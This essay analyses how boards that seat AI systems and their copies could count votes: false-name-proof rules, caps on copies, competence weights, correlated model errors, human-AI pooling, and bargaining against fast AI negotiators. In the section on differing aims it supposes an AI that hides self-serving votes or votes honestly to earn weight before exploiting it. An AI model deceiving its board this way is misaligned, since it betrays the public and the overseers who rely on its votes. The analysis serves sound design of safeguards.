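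The board could avoid this problem by dropping neutrality, for example by releasing water only if every ballot supports release. A hundred copies would then have no more power than one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that when voters judge a list of proposals item by item, the rules that resist both copying and dishonest voting adopt an item either when at least one voter wants it or when all of them do. But requiring unanimity gives a veto to a single copy and to each of the nine people. Many juries accept this because they decide one case, but a board that must choose every month which water mains to replace would probably stop replacing them.

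### Charging for votes and checking some of them

These results assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, supposed instead that each vote after the first costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If *x* voters favour one option and *y* the other, with *x* at least as large as *y* and *y* above zero, the best rule lets the leading option win with probability

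P = min(1, ½ + *c*(*x* − *y*)).

One more vote then raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, which is no more than the vote costs. With *c* = 0.15, a majority of five to four wins 65% of the time, six to three wins 95% of the time, and seven to two always wins. The rule draws lots only when the margin is below 1/(2*c*). Such close results are rare in a large electorate, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability that the majority wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

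Copies of an AI system make *c* extremely small. Suppose a contractor stands to gain $10 million from the board's decision and can run a copy through the meeting for $10. Then *c* is one millionth, and unless the vote is unanimous, an option needs a lead of 500,000 votes to win for certain instead of by lot. With nine people and a few copies on the board, any split vote is practically a coin toss. The board could charge a large fee for each new seat, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

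The good result for large electorates also fails when voters share the cost of extra votes. With *c* = 0.1 and support for each option somewhere between a third and two thirds, the best rule that resists cost-sharing groups goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in the limit of infinitely many voters. Wagman and Conitzer note that a group can share costs this way only if its members can commit to the plan. That is hard for strangers but would not be for copies that share an owner and a bank account.

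Checking identities works better, and the board need not check everyone. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for majority votes. The organisers ask for proof of identity from as many winning voters as there are losing voters, plus one. They remove the votes of any who fail to provide it and count again. In a vote of 100 to 1, they need to check only two voters. Suppose the ten copies on the water board outvote the nine people. The organisers ask all ten for proof, and if the ten count as one member, only one can provide it. The organisers remove the other nine votes, and the people win by nine to one.

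The board has to decide that ten copies are one member before any of this research applies to them. It doesn't have to make that decision for a person with ten email addresses, because who is behind the addresses is a matter of fact.

### Whether people would accept the same limits

Treating ten minds as one looks like discrimination if each would have qualified alone. Shulman and Bostrom respond by imagining humans who could reproduce and copy themselves as easily as digital minds can. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit how fast they could reproduce, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring a bond to cover the children's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most voting clones. Someone who made a duplicate might have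 to share a vote with it. Limits that would be acceptable for people with these powers may also be acceptable for digital minds.

This is a good reply to the charge of prejudice, because such a limit depends on the ability to multiply and would apply equally to biological and artificial people. Identical twins each have a vote, and nobody objects, because no party can create thousands of twins before an election. By the same reasoning, an AI person that could not be copied should not lose any of its vote merely for being artificial.

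The argument justifies restraints on the maker better than restraints on the copy, which had no say in being made. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman hold that two minds that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They add that the law might still limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to produce them. That would be hard on the copies, just as it would be hard on children to lose their votes for their parents' offences. The designer of a decision procedure therefore has reason to prefer a remedy that restrains the maker, where one is available.

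### Five remedies

A remedy has to handle other cases besides a large group of identical copies. An operator may make copies before a vote and merge them afterwards. Copies that run for years may become different minds and fairly object to still being counted as one member. Someone may also design a new mind that isn't a copy of anyone but votes as its maker wishes.

| Remedy | Copies merged after the vote | Copies that grow apart | A newly designed mind |
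|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one vote among copies | No gain | Each keeps a fraction | Has no earlier vote to share |
| Waiting period | Works if it outlasts the notice given of a vote | Each gets a full vote in time | Votes after a delay |
| Limit the creation of voters | Works | Depends on the quota | Works |
| Proof of personhood | Works | Shuts all of them out | Shuts it out |
| Cap on one system's share | Gain stops at the cap | Remain under one cap | Escapes if it counts as a new system |

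**Dividing the vote.** A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, a Less Wrong forum discussion of democracy among emulated human minds, proposed that whoever makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", should divide their voting power with it. Each of the ten copies on the water board would have a tenth of a vote, and the nine people would still outweigh them by nine to one. If one copy split again, the two would have a twentieth each. If "flesh" copies include children, a couple with three grown children would share two votes among five people. Societies give grown children full votes because they have become separate people, and a copy that has lived its own life for twenty years could claim a full vote for the same reason.

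Another contributor suggested giving copies a full vote after enough time for them to diverge, just as parents may teach children their values but must wait eighteen years for them to vote. Others replied that makers could design copies never to diverge, and that copies could easily fake whatever percentage of difference the law required. The waiting period must also run in calendar time, because a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does eighteen years of thinking in less than a week. But even a one-year wait would outlast many current AI systems.

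**Limiting the creation of voters.** Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Unlike vote-splitting, regulation can deal with newly designed minds. But a contributor to *Ideas wanted* feared that it would produce either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without rights or an underworld of copies that the government brutally repressed. Enforcement would also be intrusive, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that it would require monitoring privately owned computers.

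A water board can avoid most of this by limiting who can vote instead of how many copies can run. Its AI system may run as many copies as the work requires, but a copy gets a vote only if the existing members admit it, as a club admits members. A state that recognised artificial persons would have less freedom to do this, since it could hardly let its current citizens deny the vote to anyone they chose.

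**Proof of personhood** is evidence that an account belongs to a living person who holds no other account. Conitzer and Yokoo review several ways to get it. Official documents work, but many users refuse to hand them over. Puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers slow down automatic registration, but a patient user can still register several times by hand. Researchers have also tried to devise memory tests that a person can pass once but not twice, but as of 2010 these were far from reliable enough to use.

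Organisers can also use social networks to detect fake accounts. A cheat can easily link fake accounts to each other, but strangers will probably refuse their requests, so the fakes connect to everyone else only through the cheat's real account. The organisers can exclude any group of accounts that is connected to accounts they trust only through a single account. An AI system that worked with hundreds of people every day might have many real links, and this method would then let it through. Because no method is perfect, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer study elections whose organisers can limit false identities but not prevent them, in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*. They judge a design partly by how likely it still is to produce the correct outcome.

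Good proof of personhood solves the problem of copies when all the voters in a body are human. In a body that also has AI members, it gives a correct count of the people but doesn't settle how many votes the AI members should have.

**Capping a system's share.** The board could let copies vote but limit their combined share. If the AI system may hold at most a fraction *s* of all votes, it can have at most 9*s*/(1 − *s*) votes alongside nine people. A cap of one tenth allows it one vote, and a cap of one quarter allows it three. Three votes would settle every question on which the people split five to four. If each person is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, they will split that way on about 42% of factual questions.

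A cap also depends on what counts as one system. A developer could retrain a model slightly, give it a new name and claim a second allowance. Capping each developer or owner prevents that, but it groups together systems that may differ. A board could partly measure how much they differ by checking how often they made the same errors in past answers.

For a small board, admitting members by vote and giving each named system one seat seem enough. These rules prevent a system from gaining votes by copying itself before a vote, and they let members keep out unwanted new designs. Nobody has to decide what a person is. The rules don't give separate seats to copies that have diverged, but such copies could apply for them.

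### Votes weighted by subjective time

A mind can run faster instead of making copies. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulated mind running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a politician's four-year term would last forty subjective years for it.

The all-affected principle somewhat supports the idea. If people should have a say because decisions affect them, those affected more might deserve a larger say, and forty years under a bad government is worse than four. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a mind gains from a longer life. They expect digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands of times as fast as people, so a tenfold difference in speed is a modest example.

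However, more thinking is a weak reason for more votes. The argument assumes that the mind lives through the time in a way that matters, and nobody has shown this of current AI systems, however fast they write. Many effects also do not grow with the speed of thought. A farmer who loses a harvest to drought loses just as much however quickly he thinks. A mind that can choose its speed can also choose how long the four-year term feels. At a tenth of human speed, it would pass in less than five subjective months.

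Extra votes would not resolve the complaint anyway, because they would not shorten the term. A fast voter who loses an election has to live under the same officials for forty subjective years, whether that voter cast one vote or ten. Terms of four subjective years would resolve the complaint, but would mean an election every 146 days for everyone else.

Weighting votes by age rests on similar reasoning. A twenty-year-old with sixty years to live will be affected by a decision about reservoirs for four times as long as a seventy-year-old with fifteen, and so might claim four times the vote. Weighting by age evens out over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough has a heavier vote when young and a lighter one when old. Weighting by speed does not even out, because a person who runs at ordinary speed at twenty still does so at seventy.

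Unlike youth, speed can be bought. One reply in *Ideas wanted* objected that if emulated minds could turn money into speed, the scheme would mean roughly "more power to rich people". The questioner answered that there are probably cheaper ways to buy political influence. That may be true of advertising and donations, but their effects are uncertain, whereas buying speed would deliver votes directly. If votes were proportional to speed, someone who paid double for Claude's fast mode, which is up to two and a half times as fast, would get up to two and a half times as many votes.

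Weighting votes by speed would also undo any limit on copies. A single AI system that ran ten times as fast as the nine people on the water board would hold ten of the nineteen votes, as ten copies would. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human level, so running one system ten times as fast would take about as much hardware as running ten copies. If the board divided one vote among all copies but gave extra votes for speed, the owner could shut down nine copies, use the freed hardware to run the tenth ten times as fast, and regain all ten votes.

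## Weighing votes by competence and allowing for shared errors

Accuracy is a better reason than mere speed or ease of copying to give an AI system more votes than a person. The water board's AI system is right 90% of the time and each of the nine people 60%, so counting their votes equally on a question of fact seems wasteful. How many votes the system should have depends on how much more accurate it is and on whether the participants err independently.

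### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose one of two options is better, every voter has the same competence *p*, *p* is above one half, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. At a competence of 0.6, the majority of the nine people is right 73% of the time, and with 99 people this would rise to about 98%. About forty such people would match the AI system. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and in a large group the majority is almost certainly wrong.

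Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their errors independent, because they may all have read the same evidence. If the nine people rely on one engineer's report and it is misleading, most of them will make the same mistake. In a later version of the theorem that allows for this, accuracy still rises with the number of voters, but it levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the evidence supports the right answer. If the engineer's reports mislead readers about one decision in ten, no board of any size that relies on them can be right more than 90% of the time.

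The other condition, equal competence, no longer holds once the AI system joins. If all ten participants have one vote each and settle ties by tossing a coin, the board is right about 80% of the time, which is better than the people do alone but ten percentage points worse than the AI system alone.

### The best weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the best rule for a group whose members have the same goal but different abilities. Suppose that the two options are equally likely to be better, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that errors are independent. Group A votes to release water and group B votes against. If release is better, the probability of these votes is the product of *p* for everyone in A and 1 − *p* for everyone in B. If release is worse, it is the product of 1 − *p* for everyone in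 A and *p* for everyone in B. The board should release the water when the first product is larger, which happens when

Π *p*/(1 − *p*) over A > Π *p*/(1 − *p*) over B.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, as Berend and Sapir, in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, show. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each participant's weight is

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

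In natural logarithms, the AI system's weight is log 9, or 2.20, and each person's is log 1.5, or 0.41. The system's vote therefore counts as much as the votes of 5.4 people. If seven people oppose it and two support it, their margin of five is too small to overrule it, but a split of eight against one is enough.

The chance that at least eight of the nine people are right is 7.1%, and the chance that at least eight are wrong is 0.4%. The weighted board is right when the AI system is right and the people do not overrule it, or when it is wrong and they do:

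P = 0.9 × (1 − 0.004) + 0.1 × 0.071 ≈ 0.904.

| AI system's competence | Its weight, in people | People needed to overrule it | Accuracy of the weighted board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 6 | 77.5% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 7 | 82.6% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 8 | 90.4% |
| 98% | 9.6 | impossible | 98.0% |

When the AI system is only slightly more accurate than the people, combining their votes helps a good deal. When the system is 90% accurate, adding the nine people's votes raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They overrule the system in about one decision in a hundred, and are right two times in three when they do. Above about 97.5% accuracy, the system's vote outweighs all nine of theirs combined, so the best rule is to follow the system alone.

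Differences in ability among people rarely have such drastic effects. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when the best weighted rule gives the same results as one person, one vote. Every possible majority must outweigh the minority that opposes it. Suppose the retired hydrologist sits with eight people who are each right 60% of the time. Equal votes are still the best rule if her vote deserves less weight than two of theirs, because then she and any three colleagues cannot outweigh the other five. That is true if she is right less than about 69% of the time.

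This is awkward for anyone who justifies votes by accuracy alone. That argument supports giving everyone a vote when abilities are similar, because every extra voter helps, but on the water board it means making nine people study each proposal for a day to raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A defender of the human votes could accept this and appeal to the people's equal standing, or to questions that have no correct answer. They could also deny that the assumptions hold, the weakest of which is independence.

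### What ten copies are worth

Whatever the board decides about how many members the copies count as, it can ask how much information their votes contain. Score each copy 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let *v* be the variance of this score and *r* the correlation between the scores of any two copies. The average score of *n* copies then has variance

(1/*n*²) × [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

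The average score of *m* independent voters has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The *n* votes count in full if *r* is 0 and as a single vote if *r* is 1. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent votes. A thousand copies would be worth less than 1.7, because the number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/*r*.

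A board that ignored this and treated the ten copies as independent would give them far too much weight, equal to that of 54 people. Multiplying one copy's weight by 1.6 instead gives them the weight of about eight and a half people, so nine people who all disagreed with them could outvote them. The correction is rough because the effective number does not fully determine how accurate a vote is.

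Groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between errors can differ in how often the majority is right and how often everyone is wrong together. In two imaginary sets of ten copies, each copy is right 90% of the time and the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.6. In the first set, all ten give one shared answer on a random 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest. Their majority is right 94% of the time, and all ten are wrong together on 6% of questions. In the second set, each copy separately has a 77% chance of adopting a shared answer on every question, and otherwise answers independently. Their majority is right 90% of the time, and all ten are wrong together on 1% of questions.

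*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often a whole group fails at once. That rate limits every voting rule, since no rule can pick the right answer if nobody gave it. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on so few problems.

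### Errors that different models share

Most of the evidence suggests that models from different companies still share many errors, so a board that uses them may not get independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An independent panel may therefore become harder to assemble as models improve.

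Forecasting is closer to a water board's work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and were just as correlated after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for effective votes, the three models together count as about 1.2 votes. All three also tended to overestimate how likely events were, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

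*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests the formula most directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

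Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about one in 5,000 such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points, even though the weights were set using the correct answers. Nitzan and Paroush's weights are optimal for independent voters, but they cannot supply information that the voters lack.

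Mixing families of models helps less than one might expect. Suppose two systems check each other, and each accepts a share *p*₁ or *p*₂ of false claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to separate inaccuracy from correlation. In tests of 15 models, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier it rose slightly. The formula explains why the benefit is small. If each system accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared mistakes from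 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%.

Some combinations of models do better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their answers to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together. When they used this measure to choose varied groups of five, the groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of other groups of similar ability. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60, and correlated at 0.74 in Spiro's forecasts. The studies used different tasks and did not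 all use the same model versions, so a board would have to measure independence on its own kind of question.

People also share errors. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which make nine people worth between 2.6 and 5 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although the comparison probably favours people, because their own majority also defined the right answer. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, simulated committees of people working without AI were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. A human panel still seems to contain more independent information than an AI panel of similar size, but the water board's 73% is too high for nine colleagues who read the same reports.

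### Pooling human and AI judgments

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a less accurate person can still improve an accurate system's decisions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written medical cases and about 40,000 diagnoses by physicians. Five language models each listed their five most likely diagnoses for every case. The researchers converted all the answers into standard medical terms and gave higher-ranked diagnoses more points. They weighted each model by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all physicians the same weight because many had diagnosed too few cases to be scored individually.

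Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of either alone. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding one physician to any single model still improved its results. Individual models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician named it about a third of the time, and groups of five physicians named it more than half the time.

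The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A model that misses fewer diagnoses leaves less for physicians to add, just as the nine people add less to the water board as the AI system improves. The cases were also written summaries that editors had chosen partly for their teaching value. The experiment is good evidence that combining participants who make different errors is useful, but its percentages are a poor guide to what a hospital would gain from a 2026 model.

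The order in which people and AI give their opinions also matters. Usually, the AI system advises and a person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to compare this with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The simulations used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases.

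The gain came from cases in which the AI system was right and the first person was wrong. People who were shown the AI's correct answer accepted it only 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers reached that answer 71% of the time. The tiebreakers did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. They avoided the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, even though they had not seen its answer, which suggests that people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. People who received the wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tiebreaker procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

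This procedure would be a poor choice for the water board. If errors are independent, the person and the AI system are both right 54% of the time. They disagree 42% of the time, and the tiebreaker is then right in 60% of cases. The procedure therefore gives the right answer 79% of the time, well below the AI system's 90%, because two people can overrule a much better judge. It suits people and systems of similar ability. When their abilities differ widely, the board needs unequal weights to gain anything from pooling its votes.

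Advice may also make people's errors more alike, since nine people who consult the same system may all adopt its mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed. Spiro found no such effect in human forecasts on 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI help while making diagnoses shared fewer errors than those without it.

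### Mill, Brennan and Estlund on unequal votes

Philosophers proposed weighting votes by competence long before anyone could calculate the weights. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that almost every adult should have a vote, because everyone was entitled to a say in decisions that affected them. But he thought some people's judgment was worth more, so he wanted better-educated people to have several votes. He proposed using education and occupation, but not wealth, as evidence of ability. He also insisted that the educated, as a class, should never have enough votes to overrule everyone else. Under the best weights, the water board's AI system would stay within that limit until its competence reached about 97.5%.

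The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes a more combative case in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant can reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence, because the jury has power over the defendant's life. Brennan argues that voters also have power over other people, who therefore have a right to competent decisions. By the same reasoning, people living below the dam could object if nine people outvoted a system that was usually right about floods. Brennan discusses several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, including a council of experts that could veto laws and extra votes for citizens who pass a test of political knowledge.

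David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people do know better, but that knowing better gives no one the right to rule. He argues that those who would have to obey are owed a justification they could not reasonably reject. Claims about who is wise do not meet this standard because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, no one can identify levels of competence beyond reasonable doubt. He adds that a test might select people who share a bias it does not detect, and that this bias could do more harm than their knowledge does good. The measurements of AI models illustrate this risk, since a panel of models can score well on average and still be wrong on almost a tenth of the questions on which its members all agree.

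Estlund's first objection is weaker against the AI system than against Mill's graduates on factual questions. If the system has published flood forecasts for years and they have repeatedly proved accurate, it is hard to reasonably reject its record. But the board can rely on the forecasts without giving the system a vote, and Dahl's point about nuclear weapons experts still applies to the question of how much flood risk a village must accept.

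### Measuring competence

The board would have to measure competence before it could use the weights, and this takes more data than a small board usually has. If the AI system has been right on 90 of 100 questions, its true competence could plausibly be anywhere between 84% and 96%, so its vote might deserve the weight of four people's votes or of nearly eight. A person who has been right on 60 of 100 could deserve no weight or twice the usual amount. At one question a month, collecting these results would take more than eight years, and the board would probably have replaced the system several times by then.

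An average can also hide poor accuracy on the questions that matter most. Suppose the AI system is right 95% of the time on routine questions, which make up eight in every nine, and 50% of the time on the rest, which concern a kind of drought it has never seen. Its average is 90%, so the board gives it the weight of 5.4 people. On the unfamiliar droughts, the weighted board is right about 53% of the time, while the nine people voting alone would have been right 73% of the time. Separate weights for each kind of question would solve this, but every new category starts with no record, and someone has to decide which category a question belongs to.

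Whoever makes these decisions gains power over the result. The system's developer wants a high score, its human colleagues may want a low one, and whoever chooses the test questions can help either side. An outside body, such as a national hydrological service, could choose the questions in advance and score the answers once the outcomes are known. The board could then give every person the same weight and test only the AI system. This would lose little accuracy if the people have similar abilities, and it would avoid ranking them against one another.

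### When the better judge has different aims

The weights also depend on the members having "identical objectives", a condition stated in the first sentence of Nitzan and Paroush's abstract. Suppose the AI system's operator owns a construction firm, and one decision in ten affects the firm's profits. On those decisions the system tries to vote for the option that is worse for the public, and does so 90% of the time. It is still right on 82% of all decisions, far more than any person, so the board gives it the weight of almost four people. On the decisions that affect the firm, the board is then right only 31% of the time.

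If the board knew which decisions these were, the formula would give the system a negative weight on them, and its votes would be as useful as an honest expert's. But a system with different aims has a strong reason to hide which decisions they are. It could also vote honestly until it had earned a large weight, then use that weight on the one decision its operator cared about. Limiting the system's weight reduces what it can gain this way, but makes the board's decisions somewhat less accurate if the system is honest.

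When the farmers and the city compete for the same water, neither weighting votes by competence nor discounting them for correlation makes sense. Plurality's *⿻ Voting*, a chapter on new voting systems, proposes giving less weight to voters whose social ties make them likely to vote together, so that established blocs do not always win. It starts from the statistician Lionel Penrose's observation that independent votes partly cancel out, so that 10,000 of them have only about as much influence as a block of 100. Such a discount corrects for repeated information when ten copies answer a factual question, but when ten farmers vote together because they would all lose their harvests, it would make each loss count for less because others would suffer it too.

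## Setting deadlines and turns when some participants answer far faster

May's and Condorcet's theorems both start with a complete set of ballots, so their results don't depend on whether a voter took a minute or a week. On a real board, proposals, amendments and votes arrive one after another. The water board's AI system answers in a minute and each person needs a day, and that difference can matter even if everyone has one vote.

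Research on groups has also mostly left out time. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) note that few experiments let people decide at their natural pace. Most make everyone decide separately and then exchange information in rounds. Bargaining theorists have paid more attention to time. In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) present theories from the 1980s that model it explicitly. Bargaining is a good place to start because we can use its mathematics to calculate exactly how much advantage a difference in speed gives.

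### Bargaining when one side needs a minute and the other a day

Suppose the water board sends one of its human members to negotiate a repair contract with the contractor's AI system, and a deal would create a gain for the two sides to divide. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the sides take turns making offers, and whoever receives an offer can accept it or make a counter-offer. Delay makes any deal worth less, and neither side believes a threat that the other would regret carrying out.

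Call the contractor party 1 and the board party 2. Let *r* be a party's impatience, the rate at which a deal loses value for it, and *d* the delay before it can make a counter-offer. By refusing, party 1 reduces the value of its next deal by the factor δ₁ = e^(−*r*₁*d*₁), and party 2 by δ₂ = e^(−*r*₂*d*₂). Let *x* be party 1's share when party 1 makes the offer, and *y* its share when party 2 does. Each side offers the other just enough to make refusal pointless:

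1 − *x* = δ₂(1 − *y*) and *y* = δ₁*x*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

the standard solution for two sides with different patience, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) also states. When the delays are short, 1 − δ₂ is close to *r*₂*d*₂ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is close to *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂. Party 1's share therefore tends to

*r*₂*d*₂/(*r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂).

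If both sides are equally impatient, and the contractor takes a minute to reply while the board's negotiator takes a day, the contractor gets 1,440/1,441 of the gain, or more than 99.9%. The negotiator accepts a terrible offer at once because refusing would lose the negotiator a day, while the contractor loses only a minute by refusing.

The result changes if the AI system's impatience follows subjective time. A system that thought and grew impatient 1,440 times as fast as a person would lose as much in one minute as the person loses in a day, and they would split the gain equally. But GPT-6 Astra writes only about twelve times as fast as a person reads aloud. If the contractor's system were twelve times as impatient as the negotiator, it would still get 99.2% of the gain. In any case, the relevant impatience is probably the contractor's own, since the contractor pays interest and wages by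 the calendar.

A less realistic assumption is that the negotiator can accept at once and needs the day only to prepare a counter-offer. In practice, the negotiator may spend much of the day reading the offer before giving either answer. If accepting and refusing both take a day, refusing delays the negotiator only by the extra minute the contractor needs to reply, while the contractor has to wait another day each time it refuses. The negotiator then gets almost everything. If both sides are equally impatient, the contractor gets more than half only if the negotiator takes more than twice as long to make a counter-offer as to accept.

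| How the two sides answer | AI side's share |
|---|---|
| Person accepts at once but needs a day to make a counter-offer | 99.9% |
| Same, with the AI side 12 times as impatient | 99.2% |
| Same, with the AI side 1,440 times as impatient | 50% |
| Person needs six hours to accept and a day to make a counter-offer | 75% |
| Person needs a day for either answer | 0.1% |
| Both sides answer at the same fixed time each day | 50% |

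The last row assumes equal impatience and ignores the small advantage of making the first offer. The result holds however long the person takes to accept, up to a day, which is a strong argument for fixed rounds. But fixed rounds would be unfair to a mind that grew impatient in subjective time. In daily rounds, a mind 1,440 times as impatient as the negotiator would get less than 0.1%.

### How far the bargaining result applies

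Speed matters less if the main danger is that talks collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes impatience from the risk of breakdown as reasons to settle. If each refusal carries the same risk of ending the talks, and the participants don't mind waiting, a quick counter-offer is no better than a slow one. Delays matter again if the risk builds up with each day of talks.

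In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) also consider bargainers who lose a fixed amount for each period of delay. The side that loses less per period then gets almost the whole gain, even if the difference is tiny. In an example from their survey, three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and any division can be stable if the players are patient enough. The two-party formula therefore does not predict what a board of ten would agree on.

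Real people may also refuse insulting offers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome when the players had unequal patience, and that the players were biased towards refusing inequitable offers. A negotiator who would walk away from 0.1% has more bargaining power than the formula predicts. But an AI system that knew this could offer just enough to avoid a refusal.

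The time someone takes to answer can also reveal what they want. In bargaining experiments by Krajbich and co-authors, buyers rejected offers more slowly when they were giving up a larger gain, so sellers could learn something about a buyer's private valuation from the response time. An AI system could measure a person's hesitation precisely while avoiding giving away the same information itself by always answering after exactly one minute.

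Bargainers sometimes want their response times to reveal information. The economist Peter Cramton argued in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) that a seller who values the goods highly can prove it by waiting, because a seller eager for a deal would lose too much by doing the same. Fixed rounds remove some of this information along with the advantage of speed. That loss matters in a negotiation over price, but much less on a board whose members can explain their reasons.

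### Why a slow member looks like an absent one

Suppose eight of the nine members of the water board have split four to four on a proposal, and the ninth hasn't voted. If she has died, a board that waits for her vote will wait forever, but if she is only slow and the board goes ahead without her, her deciding vote will arrive too late.

Computer scientists faced this problem when they tried to make separate machines agree, for instance on whether a bank transfer had gone through. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered a network in which messages can take any length of time, machines can run at any speed, and one machine may crash. They proved that no procedure without randomness can guarantee both that the machines never reach conflicting decisions and that they always reach a decision.

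Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof starts from a situation in which the outcome is still open and depends on the order in which messages arrive. Suppose the next message to one machine would settle the outcome. The other machines must be able to finish without that machine, because it may have crashed, so they cannot let the outcome depend on a message that only that machine has seen. The proof shows that some order of deliveries always keeps the outcome open for another step, so it can stay open forever.

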